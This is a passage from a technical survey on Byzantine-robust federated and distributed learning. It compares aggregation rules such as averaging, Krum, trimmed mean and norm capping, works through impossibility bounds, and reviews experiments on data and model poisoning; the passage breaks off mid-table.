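Here ζ² bounds how much the honest workers' gradients differ because their data differ, and μ measures how quickly the gradient grows as the loss rises above its minimum. Combining momentum with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter, achieves an error of the same order against f fully Byzantine workers. If the loss is well conditioned, meaning its curvature does not vary too much, the number of rounds also matches the best possible under data poisoning.

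The result covers only losses for which every point with zero gradient is a global minimum, whereas a neural network's loss generally has other critical points. The comparison also concerns only the average loss that the method minimises.

Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, find that the two threats differ in how they affect the trained model's performance on new data. They use uniform stability, the most that replacing a single honest training example can change the loss on any example. A stable method cannot depend heavily on one example, which limits the gap between its performance on training data and on new data.

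For convex losses, f workers with poisoned data worsen stability in proportion to f/(n − f), where n is the total number of workers. If at least a third of the workers are Byzantine, the damage under a particular robust rule can be at least of the order of √(f/(n − 2f)). Ignoring constants, 5 bad workers out of 15 give 0.5 under data poisoning and 1 under the Byzantine model, while 49 out of 100 give about 0.96 and 4.9. When less than a third of the workers are Byzantine, Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound and rely on numerical experiments.

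The proof of this gap relies on omniscience, the power that critics find least realistic. The Byzantine workers watch all the messages and behave steadily until an honest worker's gradient shows that one training example is different. They then switch to completely different vectors, so changing that one example sends training in another direction. A worker with poisoned data cannot react this way because it commits to its data before training starts.

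*On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) makes a similar distinction in learning theory, between oblivious and adaptive adversaries. An oblivious adversary knows the learning algorithm and the true distribution, and may change the distribution before anyone draws samples. An adaptive adversary alters individual samples after they are drawn. A data-poisoning attacker is closer to the oblivious kind, while a Byzantine worker that reads the honest vectors before replying is adaptive.

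### Weaker adversaries

A natural compromise is to assume an adversary that knows the training code and the aggregation rule but has to guess the honest workers' gradients. Communication theory has long had a similar model. *Communication with Adversarial Users* (Cai, Deppe and Sangwan, 2026) distinguishes a jammer that knows how the sender and receiver encode and decode from one that also knows the message. The survey uses the first kind, partly because full knowledge makes the mathematics much harder.

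*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*, a 2026 doctoral thesis, calls guarantees that assume an omniscient attacker overly pessimistic. They often require very small step sizes, which slow training even when there is no attack. The thesis suggests studying attackers that receive information late or have limited ability to collude, but leaves this to future work, and its own theorems assume no such limits. Averaging would still fail against a delayed attacker, who can steer the average using the previous round's gradients. Delay might help more with rules that leave the attacker less room for error.

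Touat and colleagues weaken the adversary in other ways. Giskard, their system for training without a central server, computes an approximate median while keeping each participant's vector secret. The adversary must choose all the machines it will corrupt before the protocol starts. Its computing power is too limited to break the encryption, and it controls less than a quarter of the machines. Within those limits, the corrupted machines can collude and send anything.

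The adversary's fixed choice of machines matters because Giskard divides the work among small committees, whose size grows only with the logarithm of the number of participants. A random seed determines the committees once, and they stay the same afterwards. An adversary like Chen and colleagues', which can pick new machines each round, could wait for the seed and then take over a single committee by corrupting very few machines. Ruling this out lets Giskard work at a much larger scale. In experiments with up to a million participants, it reduced communication per machine by nearly three orders of magnitude compared with its closest competitor.

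*VISTA* (Akbari Nodehi, Mohajer and colleagues, 2026) changes the adversary's motives. It considers open networks that pay people to compute gradients, where attackers may outnumber honest workers. If every pair of submitted vectors is within a set distance, the server accepts the round and pays everyone. Otherwise, nobody gets paid and the model stays the same. The attackers want both to distort the gradient and to get paid, and they consider only the current round.

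Let Δ be the largest possible error in an honest vector, and let the permitted distance between two vectors be ηΔ. If Δ = 0.1 and η = 10, accepted vectors differ by at most 1. With at least one honest worker, no accepted vector can be more than 1.1 from the true gradient. The attackers know the true gradient but not the errors in the honest vectors, so they risk rejection if they go right to the limit. An omniscient attacker could avoid this risk by reading the honest vectors and placing its own just inside the limit every time.

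A generous limit lets more rounds through and speeds up early training, but the attackers' errors stop the model from improving beyond a certain point. A strict limit wastes many rounds but leads to a better final model. VISTA starts with a generous limit and tightens it as the gradient shrinks. Akbari Nodehi and colleagues prove that, in the long run, VISTA converges at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent, even if most workers are attackers.

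The proof assumes that the accepted estimates are correct on average, which excludes attackers that push the model in the same direction round after round. It also assumes that attackers want to be paid. Since every pair of vectors has to be close, a single worker that doesn't care about payment can block every update by sending a distant vector, and a worker with a persistent hardware fault could do the same by accident.

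## What must replace the average, and how many Byzantine workers can any rule bear?

The server needs an aggregation rule whose output stays useful no matter what f of the workers send. The rule can't be linear, and two colluding workers can defeat even some non-linear rules. In their March 2017 preprint, Blanchard and colleagues therefore defined a criterion, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, before proposing a rule. The criterion limits both the direction and the size of the output, and no rule can meet it unless most workers are honest.

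### Direction and size

Let G be the random vector that an honest worker sends, with expected value g, the true gradient. Let F be the rule's output after the adversary has replaced any f of the n vectors. The rule is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient, for an angle α of at least 0 and less than 90 degrees, if it meets two conditions:

- Direction: ⟨E F, g⟩ ≥ (1 − sin α) ‖g‖² > 0
- Size: for r = 2, 3 and 4, E‖F‖^r is at most a linear combination of products of honest moments, such as E‖G‖² and (E‖G‖)² for r = 2. The powers in each product add up to r.

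E stands for the expected value. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds the results. It is positive when the angle between the vectors is less than 90 degrees.

A rule meets the direction condition if its expected output always lies in a ball of radius ρ around the tip of g, where g is an arrow from the origin. A line from the origin tangent to the ball makes an angle α with g, where sin α = ρ/‖g‖, and every vector in the ball has an inner product with g of at least (1 − sin α)‖g‖². The radius must be smaller than ‖g‖, because otherwise the ball would contain the origin and the expected step could be zero.

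Suppose g = (1, 2), which has length about 2.24, and ρ is half that length. Then α is 30 degrees, and the inner product must be at least 2.5. The vectors (0.5, 1) and (2.5, 0) both meet this bound exactly. The first points the same way as g and is half as long, while the second lies outside the ball and 63 degrees away from g. The direction condition guarantees progress along g but allows some sideways movement.

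The size condition limits how long the output can be. Suppose a rule returns g + W or g − W with equal probability, where W is a vector a million units long. Its expected output is exactly g, so it meets the direction condition, yet every step moves the model far away. The size condition rules this out because its upper limit depends only on honest vectors, so the adversary cannot raise it.

The convergence proof needs both conditions. In one round, the loss changes by roughly

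−γ⟨F, g⟩ + Kγ²‖F‖²

where γ is the step size and K depends on the curvature of the loss. The direction condition makes the first term negative on average. The size condition keeps the expected value of ‖F‖² under control, so the second terms have a finite sum if the squared step sizes do. The third and fourth moments come into the part of the proof that keeps the parameters from growing without limit.

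### Averaging fails both conditions

When every worker is honest, the expected average is g, and averaging meets the direction condition with α = 0. A single Byzantine worker can make the average equal any vector U. If it chooses U = −g, the inner product with g is −‖g‖² (−5 in the example), so the direction condition fails.

If the worker chooses U = 1,000,000 g instead, the inner product is five million, which satisfies the direction condition. But the squared length of the output is 5 × 10¹², while an honest vector in the five-worker round has an expected squared length of about 5.03. The size condition fails because the worker can choose a U long enough to exceed any limit based on the honest moments.

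### Why no rule can tolerate half

Suppose a model has one parameter and four workers, two of them Byzantine. The honest workers compute the slope exactly, so they send the same number. Workers 1 and 2 send +1, and workers 3 and 4 send −1. Two situations fit these numbers:

| Byzantine workers | True slope | Expected output must be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | +1 | positive |
| 1 and 2 | −1 | negative |

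The server receives the same four numbers from the same workers in both cases, so the rule's expected output is the same in both and cannot be positive in one and negative in the other. A rule that makes random choices fails too, because the direction condition applies to its expected output.

More rounds don't help either. Suppose the loss is either ½(x + 1)², with its minimum at −1, or ½(x − 1)², with its minimum at 1. At x = 0 the slopes are +1 and −1, as in the table. In every round, the Byzantine pair can send the slope of the wrong loss, as two honest workers would if that loss were the true one. Wherever training ends, the model is at least 1 away from the correct minimum in one of the cases. Moving the minima further apart can make this error arbitrarily large.

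The same argument works whenever f is at least n/2. If three of five workers are Byzantine, two of them can imitate an honest pair with a different loss, and the third can send anything. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that resilience is in general impossible at any level of accuracy when f is this large.

Their proof for aggregation rules also shows that even a Byzantine minority can make a rule miss the honest mean. Suppose five workers send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and one of them is Byzantine. If it is worker 5, the honest workers all sent 0, and a rule that returns any value they agree on must return 0. But if it is worker 1, the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.25. The rule receives the same five values in both cases, so it still returns 0 and is off by 0.25.

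These arguments rely on the server having nothing to check the vectors against. Allouah and colleagues point out that an honest machine in a network without a server can trust its own vector, whereas a server has none it can trust. A server with some reliable data could compute a gradient itself and see which pair it matched. VISTA, the payment system described earlier, avoids the limit by assuming instead that attackers want the server to accept their work.

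### One half with a server, one third without

The generals problem has a stricter limit of one third because a traitor can tell different generals different things, which a trustworthy server prevents.

Liu, Gupta and Vaidya (2021) point out in *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* that a fully connected network can simulate the server if fewer than a third of the machines are Byzantine. Each machine sends its vector to all the others using a Byzantine broadcast procedure like the one for the generals. All honest machines then hold the same list of vectors, so applying the same rule gives them the same update.

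With 100 machines, a rule that works for any honest majority can tolerate 49 Byzantine workers if there is a server, but only 33 if the machines must imitate a server using unsigned messages. The limit is lower without a server because the machines must also make sure that they all have the same list. If the messages are signed, broadcast works with any number of faults, and the limit returns to 49.

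### The margins in the 2017 theorems

Krum scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and returns the vector with the lowest score. If worker 5 sends (−9, −18) in the five-worker round, Krum returns (0.9, 2.1), the vector that workers 3 and 4 both sent.

The theorem for Krum requires n > 2f + 2, slightly more than an honest majority. Up to f of a vector's n − f − 2 nearest neighbours may be Byzantine, which leaves at least n − 2f − 2 honest ones. The proof needs at least one honest neighbour to bound the selected vector's distance from an honest vector. Tolerating one Byzantine worker therefore takes five workers, instead of the three needed for an honest majority. The difference matters little in large systems, where Krum can tolerate 48 Byzantine workers out of 100, or 498 out of 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues therefore claimed at PODC that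 it tolerates "(asymptotically) up to half" of the workers.

The preprint left open whether the extra margin was necessary. Allouah and colleagues later proved that a close variant of Krum has a robustness guarantee requiring only n > 2f. The variant leaves out the f most distant vectors, instead of f + 1, when it computes a score.

Chen and colleagues take the geometric median of group averages. They require n ≥ 2(1 + ε)f (in their notation, m ≥ 2(1 + ε)q), where ε is any fixed positive number. The margin above 2f allows for groups whose data are misleading even though all their workers are honest.

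Any honest majority satisfies the condition for some ε, but as the Byzantine share approaches one half, ε shrinks and the guarantee weakens. With the settings that Chen and colleagues suggest, their bound on the final error contains a factor of 3 + 2/ε. This factor is 5 if a quarter of the workers may be Byzantine, 23 at about 45 per cent, and 203 at 49.5 per cent.

### How close Krum gets to a critical point

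Krum is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient only where the true gradient is long compared with the noise. Let σ be the typical length of the noise in one honest vector. Blanchard and colleagues require ησ < ‖g‖, where

η² = 2 [ n − f + ( f(n − f − 2) + f²(n − f − 1) ) / (n − 2f − 2) ]

The angle α then satisfies sin α = ησ/‖g‖. In the five-worker round, σ is about 0.17 and ‖g‖ is about 2.24. With f = 1, η is about 4.24, so α is about 19 degrees. The guarantee would no longer hold if ‖g‖ fell below about 0.73.

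Near a critical point, the gradient is too short to meet this condition. Blanchard and colleagues therefore interpret their convergence theorem as guaranteeing only that the model reaches a region where the gradient's length is at most ησ and the loss is "almost flat".

With 100 workers, the size of this region depends strongly on f:

| Byzantine workers (f) | η |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 10 | 21 |
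| 25 | 46 |
| 40 | 104 |
| 48 | 346 |

By comparison, the typical error of an average over 100 honest workers is only 0.1σ. These figures come from an upper bound in the proof, so Krum may do better, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether a smaller η was possible. Workers can reduce σ by averaging each gradient over more examples. To offset an η of 21, each worker would need about 430 examples per gradient, and to offset an η of 346, about 120,000.

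The theorem also does not say which flat region the model reaches, so the result may still be a poor model.

### Hiding in honest noise

Better rules can reduce the error from noise, but no rule can remove it. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each honest worker sends either +1 or −1. An honest worker sends +1 with probability 55 per cent if the true slope is +0.1, and 45 per cent if it is −0.1. Ten of the 100 workers are Byzantine.

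When the slope is +0.1, the 90 honest workers send +1 on average 49.5 times and −1 on average 40.5 times. Each Byzantine worker sends −1 with 95 per cent probability and +1 otherwise, which brings both average totals to 50. When the slope is −0.1, the Byzantine workers do the opposite, and the average totals are again 50. A single round therefore gives the server almost no information about which way is uphill, although 90 per cent of the workers are honest.

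Over many rounds, the server can do better by keeping a record of each worker. If the slope stays at +0.1 for 1,000 rounds, an honest worker's average will be close to 0.1, with a typical error of 0.03. A Byzantine worker that keeps sending −1 with the same probability will average about −0.9 and stand out. Alistarh and colleagues' method uses this idea to exclude workers whose running totals stray too far from the rest. A Byzantine worker can avoid exclusion only if its total deviation is about as small as an honest worker's accumulated noise. The method assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout, so it does not cover an adversary that switches machines between rounds.

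For convex losses with bounded noise, the number of rounds this method needs to bring the loss within δ of its minimum is of the order of

1/(nδ²) + (f/n)²/δ²

leaving out logarithms and a term that is usually smaller. The first part is the ordinary cost of sampling noise, which falls as workers are added. The second is the cost of Byzantine workers, and it stays the same as long as their share does. Alistarh and colleagues prove that no method can avoid either part. Their proof, which covers Byzantine shares below 10 per cent, resembles the example above. The true loss slopes gently one way or the other, and the Byzantine workers distort the mix of vectors until the two cases look alike.

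This limits the benefit of using many workers. If a tenth of them are Byzantine, (f/n)² is 0.01, which equals 1/n when n is 100. Adding workers beyond 100 brings little further speedup if the Byzantine share stays at a tenth. If the share is 1 per cent, the speedup continues up to about 10,000 workers.

### The error that remains with fixed data

In Chen and colleagues' setting, each worker uses the same data in every round, so the noise does not average out over time. Their bound on the final error with N examples, given earlier, is of the order of

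max{√(df/N), √(d/N)}

The second expression, √(d/N), is the best possible order of error even for a single machine with all the data and no faults, so Byzantine workers increase the error by at most a factor of √f, ignoring constants. With d = 1,000 and N = 1,000,000, the error is about 0.03 without faults and 0.13 with 16 Byzantine workers. More rounds would not reduce the 0.13, but 16 times as much data would bring it down to 0.03.

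Chen and colleagues suspected that a better method or a finer analysis could remove the √f factor. Alistarh and colleagues describe the method's convergence rate as a factor of √f worse than optimal.

### When honest workers have different objectives

When honest workers have different expected losses, Su and Vaidya's impossibility result rules out an exact answer in general. Liu and colleagues measure how close a method can get. Let s be the furthest that the parameters minimising the total loss of any n − f workers can move when up to f of those workers are left out and the loss is minimised again.

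Liu and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can guarantee an answer closer than s to the honest workers' minimum, and that some method always comes within 2s. So an exact answer is possible only if s is zero, meaning that the remaining n − 2f workers always have the same minimum as the larger group.

Suppose f = 1 and five workers each have the loss (x − a)², with a equal to 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0 respectively. A group's total loss is smallest when x is the mean of its values of a. Leaving out a worker shifts this mean the most when the group is 1.0, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9 and the server leaves out the worker with 1.2. The mean then drops from 1 to about 0.933, so s, the largest shift, is about 0.067. The best error any deterministic method can guarantee lies between 0.067 and 0.133.

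### From (α, f)-resilience to (f, κ)-robustness

Researchers now mostly use (f, κ)-robustness, the criterion described earlier, in which a smaller κ guarantees an output closer to the honest mean. Allouah and colleagues introduced it and proved that after enough rounds of training with full local gradients, the squared length of the remaining gradient is at most about 4κ times a bound on how much the honest gradients differ. A rule that satisfies the criterion for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, so a published value may reflect only a loose proof. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, a paper for the ICLR conference, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) therefore define κ* as the smallest value that works for a given rule. For every rule, κ* is at least f/(n − 2f), which is 0.125 with 10 Byzantine workers out of 100. In that case, their bounds place Krum's κ* between about 1.2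 and 6.6. They also give the first proof of robustness for MultiKrum, which averages several of the vectors with the lowest Krum scores. Practitioners tend to prefer it to Krum. If it averages 90 of the 100 vectors, its κ* is between 0.5 and about 2.6. This range overlaps with Krum's, so the bounds alone do not prove that MultiKrum is more robust. Allouah and colleagues' upper bound for the trimmed mean is about 0.84, which is below Krum's lower bound, so by this measure the trimmed mean is more robust than Krum in this case.

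## When does averaging break in experiments, and when does it hold up?

Averaging fails in experiments where even one Byzantine worker regularly sends very long vectors. It often still works when something limits the length of those vectors or keeps the attackers out of most rounds. The 2017 experiments used long vectors in every round. Later studies tested weaker attacks that may be closer to what real systems face, and some of them found that averaging worked well enough, or even better than the rules meant to replace it.

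### The 2017 experiments and their reviewers

For the NIPS version of their paper, Blanchard and colleagues tested Krum on two small public datasets, spambase (4,601 emails to sort into spam and genuine mail) and MNIST (60,000 images of handwritten digits). In the runs with an attack, a third of the workers were Byzantine and sent either large random vectors or the reversed gradient, scaled up. Krum did much better than averaging in these runs.

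Krum's accuracy was low without an attack because it returns a single worker's vector, and each honest worker computed its gradient on only three examples. An average over 20 such workers draws on 60 examples per round. Larger mini-batches should narrow the gap between Krum and averaging, and Blanchard and colleagues measured this by comparing errors at round 500. A NIPS reviewer objected that this was too early. Even with 100 examples per gradient, 500 rounds cover 50,000 examples, which is less than one pass through MNIST. The same reviewer noted that both datasets fit easily on one machine, so the experiments only simulated training that needs many machines.

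The reviewer who voted against the paper, arguing that real failure rates are low, said that to use Krum, a practitioner would have to be sure that 10 to 20 million examples were not enough, making distributed training necessary, and that at least 33 per cent of the machines would be Byzantine. The second condition is too strict, because one worker can already set the average to any vector. The high share in the experiments was meant to test Krum and wasn't needed to break averaging. In *Efficient Byzantine-Resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021), a single attacker sending random or negated vectors had a "devastating" effect on the mean. The reviewer's doubt is more reasonable if it is about how often even one machine will send such a vector.

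The Byzantine vectors in these early tests were enormous. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) gives the sizes for a similar experiment on MNIST, with six Byzantine workers out of 20. In one attack, every entry of a Byzantine vector was random, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 200. Averaging six such vectors with 14 honest ones leaves a random error of about 24 in every entry. With a step size of 0.1, this error would move each parameter by about 2.4 in every round, while neural network parameters are usually well below 1. In the other attack, the Byzantine workers sent the negative sum of the honest gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰.

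Theoretical work still allows Byzantine agents to send vectors of any length. *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies federated Q-learning, in which many agents learn by trial and error how to act in the same environment. Each agent estimates the long-run reward of every action in every situation, and a server combines the estimates. The Byzantine agents are omniscient and can send unbounded messages. If the server used plain averaging, one such agent among 1,000 could make the combined estimate useless.

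Maity and Mitra instead have each agent collect many samples before it sends an estimate, which brings the honest estimates closer together, and the server then combines them with a form of trimmed mean. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error is at most

1/√(λNT) + ε/√(λT)

Here N is the number of agents, T the number of samples each one collects, ε the share of agents that are Byzantine, and λ the frequency with which agents visit the rarest combination of situation and action. The second term is the effect of the Byzantine agents, and it is ε√N times the first. With one Byzantine agent among 1,000, the second term is only about 3 per cent of the first under this rule, although that same agent could ruin an average.

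### How far can bounded vectors move the average?

A short calculation explains most of the experiments on averaging. Let m be the mean of the n − f honest vectors, and suppose that every Byzantine vector B_i is within a distance A of m. The average of all n vectors is

((n − f)m + B_1 + … + B_f)/n = m + ((B_1 − m) + … + (B_f − m))/n

Each of the f differences on the right is at most A long, so the average differs from m by at most

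(f/n) × A

The shift reaches this limit when all the Byzantine vectors are equal and at distance A from m. In the earlier round with five workers, the attacker's vector (−9, −18) was 22.4 away from the honest mean of (1, 2). A fifth of that is 4.47, which is the distance from (1, 2) to the reversed average, (−1, −2). The attack on averaging works because the Byzantine model doesn't limit A.

If 0.1 per cent of the workers are Byzantine and A is ten times the length of m, the average moves by at most 1 per cent of m's length, and its direction changes by less than one degree. Other combinations give these limits, as percentages of the length of m:

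| Byzantine share (f/n) | A is 2 times m's length | A is 10 times | A is 100 times | A is 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 100% | 1,000% |
| 10% | 20% | 100% | 1,000% | 10,000% |

Below 100 per cent, the average is less than 90 degrees from m, so a short enough step along it reduces the honest workers' loss. At 100 per cent the attackers can stop the model from updating, and above that they can make its updates increase that loss.

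The honest mean shrinks as training approaches a critical point, but A may not shrink with it. Training can then stall where the honest mean still has a length of about (f/n) × A. If A stays at 10, that length is about 1 when 10 per cent of workers are Byzantine, and about 0.01 when 0.1 per cent are, which may be too small to matter.

### Capping the length of each vector

A server can limit A by capping the length of every vector at some value τ, as in the norm clipping described earlier. After capping, every Byzantine vector is at most τ long, and so is the mean of the honest vectors. Two vectors of length τ or less can be at most 2τ apart. The average therefore moves by at most

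2τ × f/n

from the mean of the capped honest vectors. With a cap of 3 in the five-worker round, the attacker's shortened vector points directly away from the honest mean, which is 2.24 long. The distance between them is 5.24, and a fifth of that is 1.05. This is how far the attacker moved the average when it reduced it from (1, 2) to (0.53, 1.06).

The share of attackers that capping can withstand depends on how well the honest vectors agree. The cap has to be about as long as a typical honest vector, because a lower cap would distort the honest vectors. If all honest vectors have length 1 and point the same way, and the cap is 1, attackers need half of the workers to stop the model.

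Suppose that honest vectors typically have length 10 but, because of sampling noise or differences in the workers' data, mostly cancel out and leave a mean of length 1. If each vector's length is capped at 10, attackers can cancel that mean once they make up about 9 per cent of the workers, the share p at which 10p = 1 − p. Capping makes a rare attacker nearly harmless, but it does not protect against every minority of attackers.

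### Attackers who rarely take part

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) made the first large challenge to the view that averaging is unsafe. They object that research on attacks had assumed an adversary who controls up to 25 per cent of the clients, and research on defences up to 50 per cent. Some of them worked at Google, whose keyboard app, Gboard, uses federated learning and has about a billion installations. An adversary with 25 per cent of those would control 250 million phones.

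They consider attacks that aim to lower a model's accuracy in general, and accept only two kinds of attacker as realistic:

- **Data poisoning without access to the model.** The attacker falsifies data on some devices before training and never sees the model. It may control up to 0.1 per cent of the clients.
- **Model poisoning with access to the model.** The attacker breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server selects one of them, and sends any vector it likes. It may control up to 0.01 per cent of the clients.

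The second limit is lower because breaking into devices takes more effort. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each and remove their protections, or rent or build a network of hacked phones. The attacker would also have to avoid detection and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that people with such access could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider who could reach a tenth or more of the clients would probably also control the server, which the usual model rules out.

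These limits are judgements about cost, and they don't rule out a determined attacker. For Gboard, 0.01 per cent is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, before other expenses.

Shejwalkar and colleagues trained models on handwritten characters (FEMNIST), small photographs (CIFAR10) and shopping records (Purchase). In their introduction they give these results for plain averaging:

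| | FEMNIST | CIFAR10 | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Clients selected per round | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| 0.1% of clients poison data | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| 0.01% of clients poison models | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain, because a later passage in the same paper gives losses of about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 for model poisoning, almost the reverse of the figures in the introduction. The paper does not explain the discrepancy.

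The data-poisoning attackers in these tests trained on examples with false labels, and using more of them made the attackers' vectors longer. Each attacker therefore had 20,000 false examples on FEMNIST and 50,000 on CIFAR10, while an ordinary client had about 20 or 50 examples. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the attackers to 1,000 times the ordinary amount, averaging lost almost no accuracy on either dataset, even with 1 per cent of the clients compromised. They recommend limiting how much data each client may use, which indirectly limits A.

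### Do these results contradict the 2017 lemma?

Shejwalkar and colleagues write that their findings "directly contradict" earlier claims that averaging cannot converge with even one compromised client. But their model-poisoning attack on plain averaging computes a harmful vector and multiplies it by an arbitrarily large constant, such as 10²⁰. They report that once the server selects a single compromised client, the model learns nothing further, as one would expect from the lemma.

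The accuracy was still 73.4 per cent partly because the attackers rarely took part. On FEMNIST, about three of the 34,000 clients (0.01 per cent) were attackers. With 50 clients selected per round, an attacker takes part about once every 200 rounds, and about 8 per cent of 500-round runs would include no attack.

The other is that Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. If an attacker first appears in round 200 and destroys the model, the recorded accuracy is still the best from the first 199 rounds. The figure of 73.4 per cent therefore probably reflects the model's accuracy before the first attack, not its accuracy at the end of training.

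The numbers for the other two datasets are harder to interpret, because 0.01 per cent of the clients is a tenth of a client on CIFAR10, which has 1,000 clients, and half a client on Purchase. If CIFAR10 had one malicious client, the server would select it about 25 times in 1,000 rounds, typically for the first time within 40 rounds or so. The experiment may have treated each selected client as malicious with a probability of 0.01 per cent, which would give two or three attacks per run on CIFAR10 and about one on Purchase, but the paper does not say so.

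These results are compatible with the lemma, which describes a round in which the Byzantine worker's vector enters the average. Blanchard and colleagues had in mind workers that take part in every round, and one such Byzantine worker is still enough to prevent convergence. Shejwalkar and colleagues show that a model can learn a good deal before a rare attacker is selected. They also found that selecting more clients per round made model poisoning more effective against averaging, because the server was more likely to include an attacker. Longer training also raises the chance that an attacker is selected at some point. At the rate on FEMNIST, the chance of 5,000 rounds without an attack is practically zero.

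An operator could save the model regularly and return to the last good copy after an attack. If the operator then stops training, the run's highest accuracy is a fair measure of the result, because a vector multiplied by 10²⁰ is easy to notice. But an attacker who expected such checks would send a shorter vector that still moved the average far enough to do harm.

It is also hard to call averaging robust when accuracy falls by ten points. On FEMNIST the error rate rises from 16.6 to 26.6 per cent, so the model makes 60 per cent more mistakes. The increase on Purchase is similar. Shejwalkar and colleagues themselves say that a fall in accuracy from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 would be significant for a production system and could give a competitor an advantage. By that standard, all three of their model-poisoning results are significant. Data poisoning lowers accuracy by at most two points,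 which is much easier to accept.

The results for capping are more persuasive than those for plain averaging. With 1 per cent of clients compromised, capping and the more elaborate rules kept the loss below one point in most settings. In a longer test, with 5,000 rounds and 0.1 per cent of clients poisoning models, MultiKrum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, while capping lost less than five points.

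Capping needs about as much computation as averaging, whereas Krum and MultiKrum compare every pair of vectors, which is slow when a round may have 5,000 clients. Without an attack, capping and plain averaging both reached 86.6 per cent accuracy on CIFAR10, while Krum reached only 46.9. The NIPS reviewers' concern about Krum's accuracy was still justified four years later, at least when clients had dissimilar data.

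Smaller systems lose the protection that rare selection provides. When up to a hundred banks or hospitals train a model together, all of them take part in every round, so a malicious one could attack from the start. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that such an attack is unlikely because these organisations have contracts with one another and professionally maintained software. In this setting, they found that false data from the organisations' own customers or patients had almost no effect on the average, but they did not test model poisoning.

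### Workers with false labels

Shejwalkar and colleagues rely on a very small f/n. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) allows a much larger share of bad workers and limits A instead. It defines label poisoning as an attack in which some workers follow the protocol exactly but have data in which any share of the labels may be false. Its example is an email system in which hackers mark spam as genuine mail to mislead the filter that learns from those labels.

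A false label can do only limited damage in a common type of classifier, softmax regression. The classifier has a separate set of parameters for each class and predicts a probability p_k for every class k. For an example with features a, such as the brightness of each pixel, the gradient for class k is

- (p_k − 1) a, if the label is k
- p_k a, if the label is anything else

Since p_k is between 0 and 1, no part of the gradient is longer than a, whatever the label. Changing the label only moves the −1 from one class to another. For features that are never negative, Peng and colleagues prove that A is at most 2√K times the length of the longest average feature vector of any worker, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the factor is about 6.3. They don't prove a bound for neural networks, but the distance also stayed bounded when they measured it during training.

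Their main theorems compare averaging with robust rules. Let δ be the share of poisoned workers, f/n. Let ξ be the largest distance between one honest worker's gradient, computed on all its data, and the mean of all honest workers' gradients. A large ξ means that the honest workers have dissimilar data. Each robust rule has a constant ρ, such that its output is never further from the honest mean than ρ times the largest distance of any honest vector from that mean. After many rounds of training with momentum, the average squared length of the remaining gradient is at most of the order of

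- δ²A² for averaging
- ρ²ξ² for a robust rule

The first expression is the square of the limit derived above, (f/n) × A. Both expressions omit the same constants, so the comparison depends on whether δA is smaller than ρξ. Peng and colleagues prove that when up to a third of the workers are poisoned, no rule can have a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ). Averaging therefore has the better guarantee whenever A is less than ξ/(1 − 2δ), which is 1.25 times ξ when 10 per cent of the workers are poisoned.

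They also show that no method can guarantee an error below the order of δ² times the smaller of A² and ξ², unless it knows which workers are poisoned. If A is no larger than ξ, averaging achieves this and is the best possible choice, apart from constants. The guarantees when A equals ξ are as follows, in multiples of ξ² and without constants. FABA is a rule that repeatedly discards the vector furthest from the mean:

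| Rule | 10% poisoned | 30% poisoned | 40% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.016 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Centred clipping | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| FABA | 0.02 | 9 | none |

These are upper limits, so a rule may do better in practice than its entry. Averaging and the trimmed mean are close at 10 per cent, and the gap becomes large only when many workers are poisoned.

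### Why dissimilar honest data favours the mean

Robust rules discard or weaken unusual vectors, and when workers have different data, an honest vector can be the most unusual one. Suppose nine of ten workers are honest and each has images of a different digit, while the tenth has false labels. Consider one parameter that matters mainly for recognising the digit 3. The worker with the 3s sends −18 for this parameter, the other eight honest workers send +1, and the tenth worker sends +5. The mean of the honest values is −1.11.

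The average of all ten values is −0.5, which has the right sign but is too small in magnitude. The trimmed mean discards the lowest and highest values, −18 and +5, and returns +1. This moves the parameter in the wrong direction, because the rule has discarded the value from the only worker with 3s in its data. The median is also +1.

If the honest workers had similar data, each might send −1.11. The average would still be −0.5, but the trimmed mean would be −1.11, exactly the honest mean. If the tenth worker could send +1,000, the average would be about 99 in both cases, far worse than the trimmed mean. Averaging is the better choice only if honest workers differ a great deal and bad workers cannot send values much more extreme than the honest ones.

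Peng and colleagues found this pattern in experiments with ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker replaced each label b with 9 − b. In the other, it used whichever label the current model considered least likely. They trained softmax regression and a small neural network on MNIST, and a convolutional network, a type designed for images, on CIFAR10. They divided the data in three ways:

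| Division of the data | Softmax regression | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|
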